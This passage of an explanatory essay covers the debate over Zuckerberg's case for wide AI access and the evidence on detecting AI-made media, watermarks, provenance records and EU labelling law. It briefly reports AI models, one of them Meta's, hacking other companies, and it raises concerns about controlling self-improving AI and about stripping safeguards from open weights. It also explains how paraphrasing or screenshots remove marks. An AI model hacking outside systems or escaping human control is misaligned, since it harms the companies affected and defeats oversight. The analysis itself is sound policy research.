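Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for estimating the risk. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear, and he says labs should keep reducing these risks in their models in the meantime.

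The record he cites comes from a time when would-be attackers had to find expertise on their own. If AI can supply some of it, the record is a poor guide to the future.

Zuckerberg wants governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants faster development of cures and vaccines, partly through quicker testing and approval by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Controls on materials don't depend on AI progress, so a government could tighten them during a pause in AI development. Faster approval would bring defenses into use sooner. Only the discovery of new treatments might need stronger models, and those treatments must still be tested, manufactured and delivered before they protect anyone.

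### Distribution and speed

Zuckerberg makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that people are safer when many of them have the strongest AI, and the second is that they are safer when stronger AI arrives sooner. Either could be true without the other. A country could slow the training of new models and still publish the weights of every model it finished. Labs could also train as fast as possible and keep the results to themselves. Zuckerberg considers that the most dangerous scenario, so by his own account, speed without distribution makes people less safe.

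Zuckerberg's thought experiment, his point about computing power and his comparison with open-source software all support distributing powerful AI widely, and they would do so equally well if new generations of models came every two years instead of every six months. Slower progress might even serve his purpose better. A three-month lead gives a lab a larger advantage when models improve quickly, so anyone who fears that one lab will dominate has a reason to prefer slower progress.

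Wide distribution gives criminals their tools sooner, so it reduces exposure only if it speeds up defenders by more. In the example where criminals lag by 3 months and defenders by 9, suppose developers publish every model immediately, so criminals have no lag. Exposure falls from 6 months to 5 if wide access also lets defenders finish in 5 months, but rises to 7 if they still need 7. Whether publication saves defenders more than 3 months could easily differ between software and voice fraud.

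Zuckerberg gives two arguments for speed itself. He expects scientific progress to be the long-run answer to the risks that science creates, and he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Only the first argument is about protection from misuse, and it concerns the long term, whereas a new capability is most dangerous soon after it spreads. The second, like Gates's objection in 2023, applies only to a one-sided slowdown.

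### Removable safeguards and an uncertain balance

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, answered the op-ed and the publicity around it in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares Zuckerberg's position to the claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He first objects that the open-source analogy addresses accidental flaws, while security experts mainly fear deliberate misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and adapt it for attack.

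Zuckerberg's best reply is that restrictions also take powerful AI away from the people who look after the many small, obscure systems that no government will ever get to. He adds that cutting off foreign open-source models wouldn't work. Both points have some force, but criminals could still remove a model's safeguards. He is in effect arguing that this loss is worth accepting, which is true only if defenders gain more from the same model than criminals do.

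Wroe also doubts that a balance would ever be reached. Cold War strategists struggled to keep two nuclear powers stable, and universal access would create 8.3 billion players. Even if a balance came eventually, he warns, the world might first go through "cyber and other security carnage". The nuclear comparison is imperfect because nuclear stability depended on the threat of retaliation, whereas software owners can fix the vulnerability itself. His point about the transition is harder to rebut. The essay's response is early checkpoints, which would protect critical infrastructure far sooner than a small business.

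Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has expressed a similar fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that the wide spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe.

Wroe's last objection is that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats, the worst danger, from his strategy, so the strategy can't be very reliable for hacking either. This doesn't follow, because Shevlane and Dafoe give a good reason to treat the two fields differently: people can usually patch software but often can't remove the body's vulnerability to disease. The exception does show that a balance of power isn't a general answer to misuse, and that each field needs its own argument.

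### Harms that allow no second attempt

In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Zuckerberg's promise to adjust if harmful examples emerge suits a danger that starts small, such as a new kind of fraud, but the first engineered pandemic could already be a catastrophe. His better answer to that threat is controlling physical materials, which can work before anyone attacks. For a catastrophic cyberattack, he offers early checkpoints, which help only if the repairs are in place in time.

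Newton also observes that the essay's policies match Meta's commercial interests. Meta would profit from faster approval of data centers and from legal protection for training its models on the output of stronger ones, and it released a new open-weight model the day the essay appeared. These interests don't settle the argument, just as Andreessen's investments didn't, because companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in restriction. Newton discloses that his fiancé works for one of them, Anthropic. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future calls Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agrees with him that shared access to open-source AI matters for protection against AI hacking.

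### Control over the AI itself

Newton's deeper complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the same objection more bluntly. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Aguirre pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and he called on governments to arrange a pause.

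Zuckerberg answers that many AI agents, each serving a different person or business, would compete and check one another as people do in an economy. This requires agents to do what their users want, which he calls alignment. He argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use and scrutinize agents. He wants labs to watch the objectives of self-improving systems carefully and coordinate if anything harmful shows up.

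An AI agent's popularity is weak evidence that it is under control. People keep using products that rarely fail, but even a rare failure matters a great deal if it is a break-in at another company. Agents that share a fault, perhaps because they run on the same model, may also fail to check one another. A fraudster, too, wants an agent that faithfully serves its user. Zuckerberg mentions "legal and safety boundaries", but anyone can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model.

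Wang gave Aguirre some support in November. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better AI. Zuckerberg could agree, since he doesn't want self-improvement to go unconstrained, and in September he urged companies to put most of their computing power into serving people instead of racing toward it. But Wang found it equally hard to imagine control over a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as humans in every field. If Wang is right, distributing such systems widely would not be enough to keep people in charge of them, and building them sooner would leave less time to work out how to control them.

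## Detecting AI-made images, video, voice and text

Gates expected fakes and the tools that expose them to take turns pulling ahead, and researchers have now tested those tools often enough to check his prediction. A detector is software that judges from content alone whether AI made or altered it. Unlike a watermark or a signed record of a file's origin, it needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, so in principle it could expose a forger who is trying to hide. Here, the case for faster AI progress depends on whether stronger AI has improved detectors as much as it has improved fakes.

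### How a detector learns

Most detectors are classifiers. A developer collects real and fake items, labels them, and trains a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. The user then picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it counts as fake. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company built a text detector. OpenAI paired human and AI passages on the same topics, so that the topic wouldn't reveal the source, and trained a language model to tell them apart.

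Nobody specifies which features the network uses. In images it may detect faint irregularities in the pixels, and in video it can also use changes between frames. Early face swaps had visible flaws, such as doubled eyebrows where the software had blended two faces badly, or eyes that drifted in different directions.

Some text detectors measure how likely a passage's words are according to a language model, since models generate text from words they rate as likely. DetectGPT, a well-known example, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the changes make it less probable, which they tend to do if a model wrote the original. This method needs no training examples. But Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that it works best with access to the model that produced the text, and an investigator may not know which one that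 was.

A trained network will use anything that separates its examples, including accidents of how someone collected them. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found a case of this in Skyra, a detector for AI video. One version of Skyra caught 34 percent of a generator's fakes when the clips varied in length, and 96 percent when the same generator made them all about five seconds long. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture, and in its training data an ending at exactly 5.00 seconds was correlated with the correct label. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's average accuracy on real and fake clips fell from about 69 percent to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

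A detector that has learned genuine traces of AI generation may still become less accurate when generators change. A network that looks for the seam around a swapped face won't find one in a video that AI made from scratch. Companies also keep removing the visible faults that customers dislike from their generators, so traces can disappear even when nobody is trying to fool a detector.

### Scoring a detector

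The true positive rate is the share of fakes that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item tends to raise both rates. A detector that flags everything catches every fake, but it is useless because it also flags every real item.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank real items as more suspicious than fakes.

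A detector with a good AUROC may still be unusable in practice. A platform that can tolerate few false alarms has to set a high threshold, and it needs to know how many fakes the detector still catches at that threshold. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, warns that AUROC alone makes voice detection look better than it is, because detectors with good scores can still make many errors once a threshold is set.

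### The record from 2020 to 2024

In December 2019 Facebook (now Meta) opened the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with $1 million in prizes. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company filmed 3,426 paid actors and made fakes from part of the footage, mostly by swapping faces. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. They could check their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips, but the prizes depended on a hidden set of 10,000. Half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and fakes made up half of the whole hidden set.

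Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants entered. The best model on the public test was right 82.56 percent of the time, while the model that won was right 65.18 percent of the time on the hidden set. The winner had ranked fourth on the public test, and the runner-up had ranked thirty-seventh.

Part of that drop came from the organizers altering many hidden clips to make the test harder, sometimes in ways entrants had never seen, such as putting a dog mask or a crown of flowers over the face. But ordinary internet footage was also hard, with a best AUROC of 0.734. Dolhansky and colleagues take this as evidence that training on staged fakes carries over to real-world ones. It does to some extent, though anyone could make these fakes with a consumer graphics card and free software.

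Detection has worked less well for text. OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a set of difficult English passages, it caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters and warned that users could edit AI text to evade it. The company withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy. OpenAI was about as well placed as any developer to build a detector, since it could generate as much training text as it liked from its own models, but it still wrote that it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

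*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects material that was already circulating, whereas contests and challenge sets use material that researchers chose. The items came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used in 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled it by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation.

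Open-source detectors that had scored almost perfectly in earlier tests did badly. The video detector GenConViT fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.63, and the voice detector AASIST from 1.00 to 0.43. On average, AUROC dropped by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial products did better, with top accuracies of 78 percent on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would reach at least 90 percent, because their own labelers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten.

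Some of these figures understate how accurate detectors are on typical items, because people tended to send TrueMedia.org things they couldn't judge for themselves, which were harder than average. The audio result overstates accuracy, because the labelers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake.

When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the rest, GenConViT's AUROC rose to 0.82, and the best retrained voice detector came within three points of the best commercial product's accuracy. Videos that AI had made from scratch, using the method behind OpenAI's Sora, lowered the accuracy of two of the video detectors by 21 points before retraining and by about 5 afterward. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the commercial products' advantage comes mainly from better training data.

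### Tests on current generators

Detectors now look strongest on images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector called FOX, which achieved a mean AUROC of 0.961 across 33 generators. On the 14 that appeared after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v7, it scored 0.934, while four rival methods trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888. So an image detector can work on generators newer than those it was trained on, although even FOX scored somewhat lower on them. FOX's developers ran this test themselves, on images that had not been altered to evade detection. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

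Detectors do much worse on video. Liang and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine generators the opening frame of a clip and a written description, and the generators produced 16,056 fake continuations. This imitates a forger who starts from a genuine news photograph. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 0.676 and 0.986 in earlier tests, but here their average AUROC ranged from 0.439 to 0.573, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of real clips, they caught between 3 and 8 percent of the fakes, about what random flagging would achieve. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* had reported similar results in January 2026, with two general video classifiers averaging 0.52 and 0.56 on closed generators such as Sora and Kling.

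Results for voice detection vary widely. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a company's report on its own product, gives three errors in 4,524 files, or 99.93 percent accuracy. An outside firm, Podonos, ran the test and keeps the answers private so that vendors can't train on them. *RVCBench* (2026) shows that freely available tools can do badly. It measures the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The rate for one detector, AASIST, was 0 percent on one voice cloner and 57 percent on another. A stronger detector's rate ranged from 1 to 29 percent.

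A bank that pays for the best product may therefore be well protected, while someone who downloads a free tool could get results worse than guessing. Fake voices may also be harder to detect in real calls than in test files. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, background music alone was associated with an 18 percent drop in the accuracy of retrained audio detectors, and forgers commonly add such music.

### People without help

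Many people have no detector and rely on their eyes and ears. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people difficult Midjourney images mixed with real photographs. They were right 54 percent of the time and improved little with repeated attempts. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged video clips and got 60 percent right overall, but recognized only 43 percent of the clips AI had made from a text description.

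The 20 reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study labeled 60 percent of fakes as generated, but only 41 percent of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest to detect of the nine generators. In *DF26* (2026), people identified one generator's clips as fake only 25.2 percent of the time. They called real videos fake at nearly the same rate, 24.0 percent, which is what one would expect if they couldn't tell the two apart.

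AI-made voice and text are no easier to detect. In studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80 percent of cases, and after five minutes of conversation they mistook GPT-4o's writing for a human's 77 percent of the time.

Gates also hoped that people would learn to be wary, and to some extent they have. But wary people who can't tell real from fake will also disbelieve true reports. Liang and colleagues' reviewers labeled 23 percent of real crisis footage as generated. Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) is about a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious media together. It cites evidence that people and detectors make different mistakes, so a crowd that can see a detector's result may do better than either alone. Group review takes too long, though,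 to help someone on the phone with a supposed relative.

### A ceiling on any detector

Some of these failures come from poor training, and better detectors could fix them. Others would be permanent if fakes became statistically identical to real content. Sadasivan and colleagues quantify that limit for text using the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a human writes it and the probability that the machine does. It is 0 if the machine produces each text exactly as often as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

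TV is also the largest gap in probability that the two sources can give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set, so at every threshold

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate can't exceed 1 either. The area under this ceiling is the best possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The 1/2 is the area under the line for random guessing. Raising the whole line by TV adds TV to that area, and TV²/2 is subtracted to remove the corner that would rise above 1.

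With TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so no detector could do much better than guess from a single text. The limit is stricter for anyone who must avoid false accusations. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a detector could catch at most 51 percent of AI texts with TV = 0.5 and 11 percent with TV = 0.1. A university could catch 90 percent of machine-written essays while flagging 1 percent of honest ones only if TV were at least 0.89.

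This is a prediction about progress only if better models write more like humans. Sadasivan and colleagues support that assumption with a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The larger the model, the closer its sequences came to those in human web text. This is a crude measure of one early family of models. A company that trains its chatbot to be thorough and polite may also make it write less like people usually do. But a forger can train a model to imitate particular people, and can disguise its text afterward. When Sadasivan and colleagues used other software to paraphrase AI text, the AUROC of detectors based on word probability fell from 0.965 to 0.252.

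The bound holds for any two distributions, so it applies to images and voices too. But a low detection score doesn't prove that fakes closely resemble real media, because the detector may just be bad. When Liang and colleagues had one generator make clips from text alone, an older detector called CNNSpot scored 0.159 on them. Reversing its verdicts would have given 0.841. The fakes therefore differed clearly from real footage, perhaps only in resolution, but CNNSpot misclassified the difference as a sign of authenticity. At least some current video fakes are thus still detectable in principle.

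### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that it applies to a single text. An investigator who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read all its posts, and small differences between human and AI writing add up across them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase appears in 55 percent of a bot's posts and 45 percent of a person's, and the posts are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. An investigator with one post can guess correctly at best 55 percent of the time. Checking whether the phrase appears in more than half of the posts gives the right answer about 84 percent of the time with 100 posts, and about 98 percent with 400.

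Chakraborty and colleagues show that this holds generally. The TV between two collections of *n* samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

If a better model halves the difference between AI and human writing, an investigator needs about four times as many posts to detect it. Detection gets harder as models improve, but it stays possible as long as some difference remains. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing cut performance by about 15 percent, but longer passages still helped.

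The reply depends on all the samples coming from the same source, so an account that alternates between a person and a machine would make the result less clear. The method also fails against a propagandist who runs 1,000 accounts with one post each, unless the platform first works out that the accounts belong together. The samples must also be fairly independent. A hundred copies of one message provide little more evidence than the first copy, and Chakraborty and colleagues' formula requires more samples when they are dependent. Finally, the mathematics describes the best possible detector, which uses the actual probability that each source would write each text. Real detectors have to estimate those probabilities from examples, which go out of date as new models appear.

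A platform that looks for bots can often meet these conditions, but a teacher with one essay or someone who has just received a short voice message can't.

### When most flags are wrong

If fakes are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's one million uploads are fake, and its detector flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real items. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 real items, so only about 15 percent of its 58,500 flags are correct.

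The table varies these invented figures. The detector always catches 90 percent of fakes.

| Fakes among one million items | False positive rate | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | about 1 | 50,000 | about 0.002% |

Dolhansky and colleagues made this argument in 2020 and thought that face-swapped videos might be fewer than one in a million. They proposed scoring detectors by a weighted precision. With *TP* for fakes correctly flagged, *FP* for real items wrongly flagged, and α for how many times rarer fakes are in real traffic than in the test, it is

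*TP* / (*TP* + α*FP*)

When they set α to 100, the precision of even the best entries in the Facebook contest dropped steeply.

For a large platform, cutting false alarms matters more than catching the last few fakes. Reducing the false positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the rate that Neural Defend reports for voice, raises the share of correct flags from 15 to 90 percent. Fact-checkers have an advantage because the clips that reach them are already suspicious. If half of those clips are fake, a flag from the mediocre detector is right 95 percent of the time. A platform can get some of the same benefit by using a detector only to choose what its staff examine, and by looking at an account's other posts before it acts.

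### Whether better AI has helped detectors

Advocates of speed would expect frontier progress to improve detectors as well as fakes. Liang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by asking general-purpose models to judge their videos. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with an average accuracy of about 63 percent on real and fake clips. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled nearly everything real and caught under 5 percent of the fakes. Larger models didn't reliably do much better. Between the 0.8-billion-parameter and 122-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, AUROC rose from 0.510 to 0.658 on one generator's videos but only from 0.505 to 0.527 on another's. Models released since that August may do better, but by then no general-purpose model had become good at detecting fake video without special training, as Mythos Preview had at finding software flaws.

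A plausible reason for the difference is that developers of generators aim for realism, so each advance tends to remove the evidence that detectors need. Better reasoning doesn't help a model much to detect a fake if the clip contains no visible mistake.

So far, frontier progress has helped generators more than detectors. The gap is smaller for platforms and banks, which can collect many samples from one account, pay for the best voice and image detectors, retrain them when a new generator appears, and have staff check the results. On current evidence, they can keep up with fake images and perhaps cloned voices, but not yet with the best fake video.

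A person who faces one call or one clip has almost none of these advantages. The clip has often passed through several apps, which destroys evidence. Liang and colleagues imitated reposting by recompressing and shrinking their videos, lowering the frame rate and adding a news-style badge. Detectors built on multimodal models then caught 1.4 percent of the fakes, down from 46 percent. Part of the drop came from the badge, which changed nothing in the scene. Better generators have mostly made things worse for this person, and hanging up and calling back on a known number is a better defense than any software.

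Faster progress would also give detector builders less time with each generator before the next one arrives. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, they mainly lacked recent examples. Companies could supply those by giving trusted detector builders a large batch of a new generator's output some weeks before release. This would shorten the defense lag without making any model more capable. It wouldn't help against a forger who trains a private model or alters a public model's output until it gets past the detectors.

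## Watermarks, signed records and labeling rules

The alternative to detection is to mark a file when it is made, in a form that software can check later. An AI company can add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in its model's output. A camera maker or an AI company can attach a provenance record, signed data on where the file came from and how it was edited. Because neither method relies on flaws in the fake, more realistic generators don't weaken them as they do detectors. But neither method works on a forger who won't cooperate.

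### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word has a 55 percent chance of being "overcast" and a smaller chance of being "grey".

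One kind of watermark changes a language model's odds of choosing each word. The company keeps a secret key, in effect a long number. Before each word, the software combines the key with the preceding few words to divide the vocabulary into favored words and the rest, and makes the favored ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so no particular word becomes noticeably common. To test a passage, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the favored words.

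Unmarked text contains some favored words by luck. Let *T* be the number of words, γ the share of the vocabulary that is favored at each step, and *g* the number of favored words in the passage. Ordinary text should have about γ*T* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The test score is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

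If γ = 0.5, 200 words of ordinary text should include about 100 favored words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 has a *z* of about 4.2. The table compares this with three weaker cases, also using invented numbers and γ = 0.5. The last column is calculated as if the words were independent.

| Passage | Words | Favored words | *z* | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
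| Marked text | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Short marked message | 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 1 in 8 |
| Marked text after someone replaces half the words | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |
| Marked text with only 30 free choices | 200 | 112 | 1.7 | 1 in 20 |

The short message has the same share of favored words as the first passage, but 20 words are too few to rule out luck. The third row overstates the watermark's strength, because replacing one word also changes the divisions for the next few. The last row represents factual writing, where most words have no good substitute. The key can influence only the 30 free choices, so even if 27 of them are favored, the other 170 words dilute the signal.

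A watermark's main advantage over a detector is that the company can calculate the false positive rate in advance. If a platform tested a million human-written posts and flagged those that scored 4.2 or more, it would expect about 13 false alarms. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000. The watermark's rate also stays the same when a new model comes out, because it depends on the key and not on how people or models write.

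### SynthID and the Claude watermark

The best-known watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Google has used it on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every. The United Nations University cites coverage saying that it also works on photos, audio and video. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both put it on AI-generated images.

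OpenAI was slower to mark text. By August 2024, its ChatGPT watermark and detection tool had been working for about a year, but its staff disagreed over whether to release them. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. A company that marks its output may lose customers to rivals that don't.

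In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID's text watermark, part of a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Unlike the method above, it keeps the odds of each word the same and changes only the source of the randomness. Where an ordinary model would use an arbitrary random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey", Claude uses a number derived from the key and the preceding words. Someone with the key can then check whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced.

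Anthropic compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same, but anyone who knows pi can later recognize the sequence. Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users to test the effect on quality, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) reports that Claude's users were split. One complaint, noted in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026), was that the marks can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for the test to detect. But it concedes that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that a translation carries the full mark because Claude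 chose every word. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will therefore hand in a marked essay. The watermark carries no information about the user, so it can't show who asked for the text or why.

Southern also noted that Anthropic had not published a detection tool at launch. The tool was still in private preview in early December. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the organizations that can apply to use it, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations. A university can apply to test a student's essay, but students are not on the list. Restricting access has a security benefit, because someone with free access to the detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

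### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use it, and Claude attaches C2PA records to the images it makes.

When a camera takes a picture, its software computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a private key that only the manufacturer or the device holds. An editing program can add a second signed record that describes the changes and refers to the first.

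To check the picture, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the hashes won't match. The software then uses the signer's public key to confirm the signature, and a list of trusted certificates to confirm that the key belongs to the named signer. To forge a valid record, someone would have to steal a private key or get a trusted signer to sign a false record.

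Removing a record is much easier than forging one. The record sits in the file's metadata, which is separate from the picture itself. As Anthropic warns, converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can lose the metadata. If a social media platform strips the records when it compresses uploads, its users see the same picture, but their software finds nothing to check. A genuine news photograph then lacks a record, just like a fake that never had one. The platform could avoid this by reading the record before compression and showing the result next to the picture, but it would have to choose to do so.

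A valid record also proves less than people may assume. If someone photographs a screen showing a fake, the camera will still sign a valid record for that photograph.

### What European law now requires

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (official wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is exempt.

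Organizations and professionals who use such systems have a separate duty to tell viewers when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted that July, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking output, so they could adapt without disrupting the market. That period is now over. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement.

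The law leaves the technical method to the companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June, specifies methods for companies that choose to sign it. According to the code, no single technique is good enough for most content that people can share online, so signatories must put a signed record in the metadata of images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. The watermark may survive when a platform strips the record. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

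Signatories must also offer free detection tools, although they may limit text detection to verified experts because it is less reliable. The law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that they must have a way to make detection work across different companies' marks by February 2, 2027. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try one company's tool after another, since each can recognize only its own company's key.

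Signing the code is voluntary, and the amending regulation states that following such a code creates no legal presumption of compliance. But signatories can point to the code's measures when an authority asks how they comply, while other companies have to justify their own methods. By November 18, according to the European Commission, 103 organizations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include Midjourney or ByteDance, whose Seedance 2.0 made the fakes that Liang and colleagues found hardest to detect. The law still applies to both companies if they serve European users.

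### What the rules miss

The simplest way for a criminal to avoid a mark is to run an open-weight model on a private computer. The user controls the software that picks each word or produces each image, and can remove the step that adds the mark. A criminal using a commercial service can have another model paraphrase the text, or take a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the signed record.

The European Commission says the duty to label deepfakes doesn't cover people acting privately, even if they post their deepfakes on social media. A fraudster who earns a regular income from cloned voices probably counts as a professional under these rules, and so should disclose at the start of each call that the voice is fake, but is unlikely to comply. The marking duty doesn't cover computer code, so nobody has to mark AI-written malware.

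For these reasons, the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that something is real. Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 suspicious clips, half of them fake, and only 10 percent of the fakes carry a mark because most forgers avoid or remove it. Of the 950 unmarked clips, 450 are fake, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

Signing real recordings could work better, but only once nearly everyone does it. Suppose there are 500 genuine clips and 500 fakes, and none of the fakes carry a valid record. If 10 percent of the genuine clips carry one, an unsigned clip has a 53 percent chance of being fake. If 90 percent do, the chance rises to 91 percent, because only 50 of the 550 unsigned clips are genuine. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when phones, cameras, editing programs and platforms all support the same standard.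 Even then, viewers would have good reason to disbelieve the 50 unsigned genuine clips, which might come from people with old phones or from witnesses who removed the record to protect themselves.

### Who bears the cost

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objects that mandatory marking burdens honest people who use AI openly through an ordinary service, since anyone who intends to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. The writer of the translated essay could be harmed if a teacher or employer treats the mark as proof of cheating, although it shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

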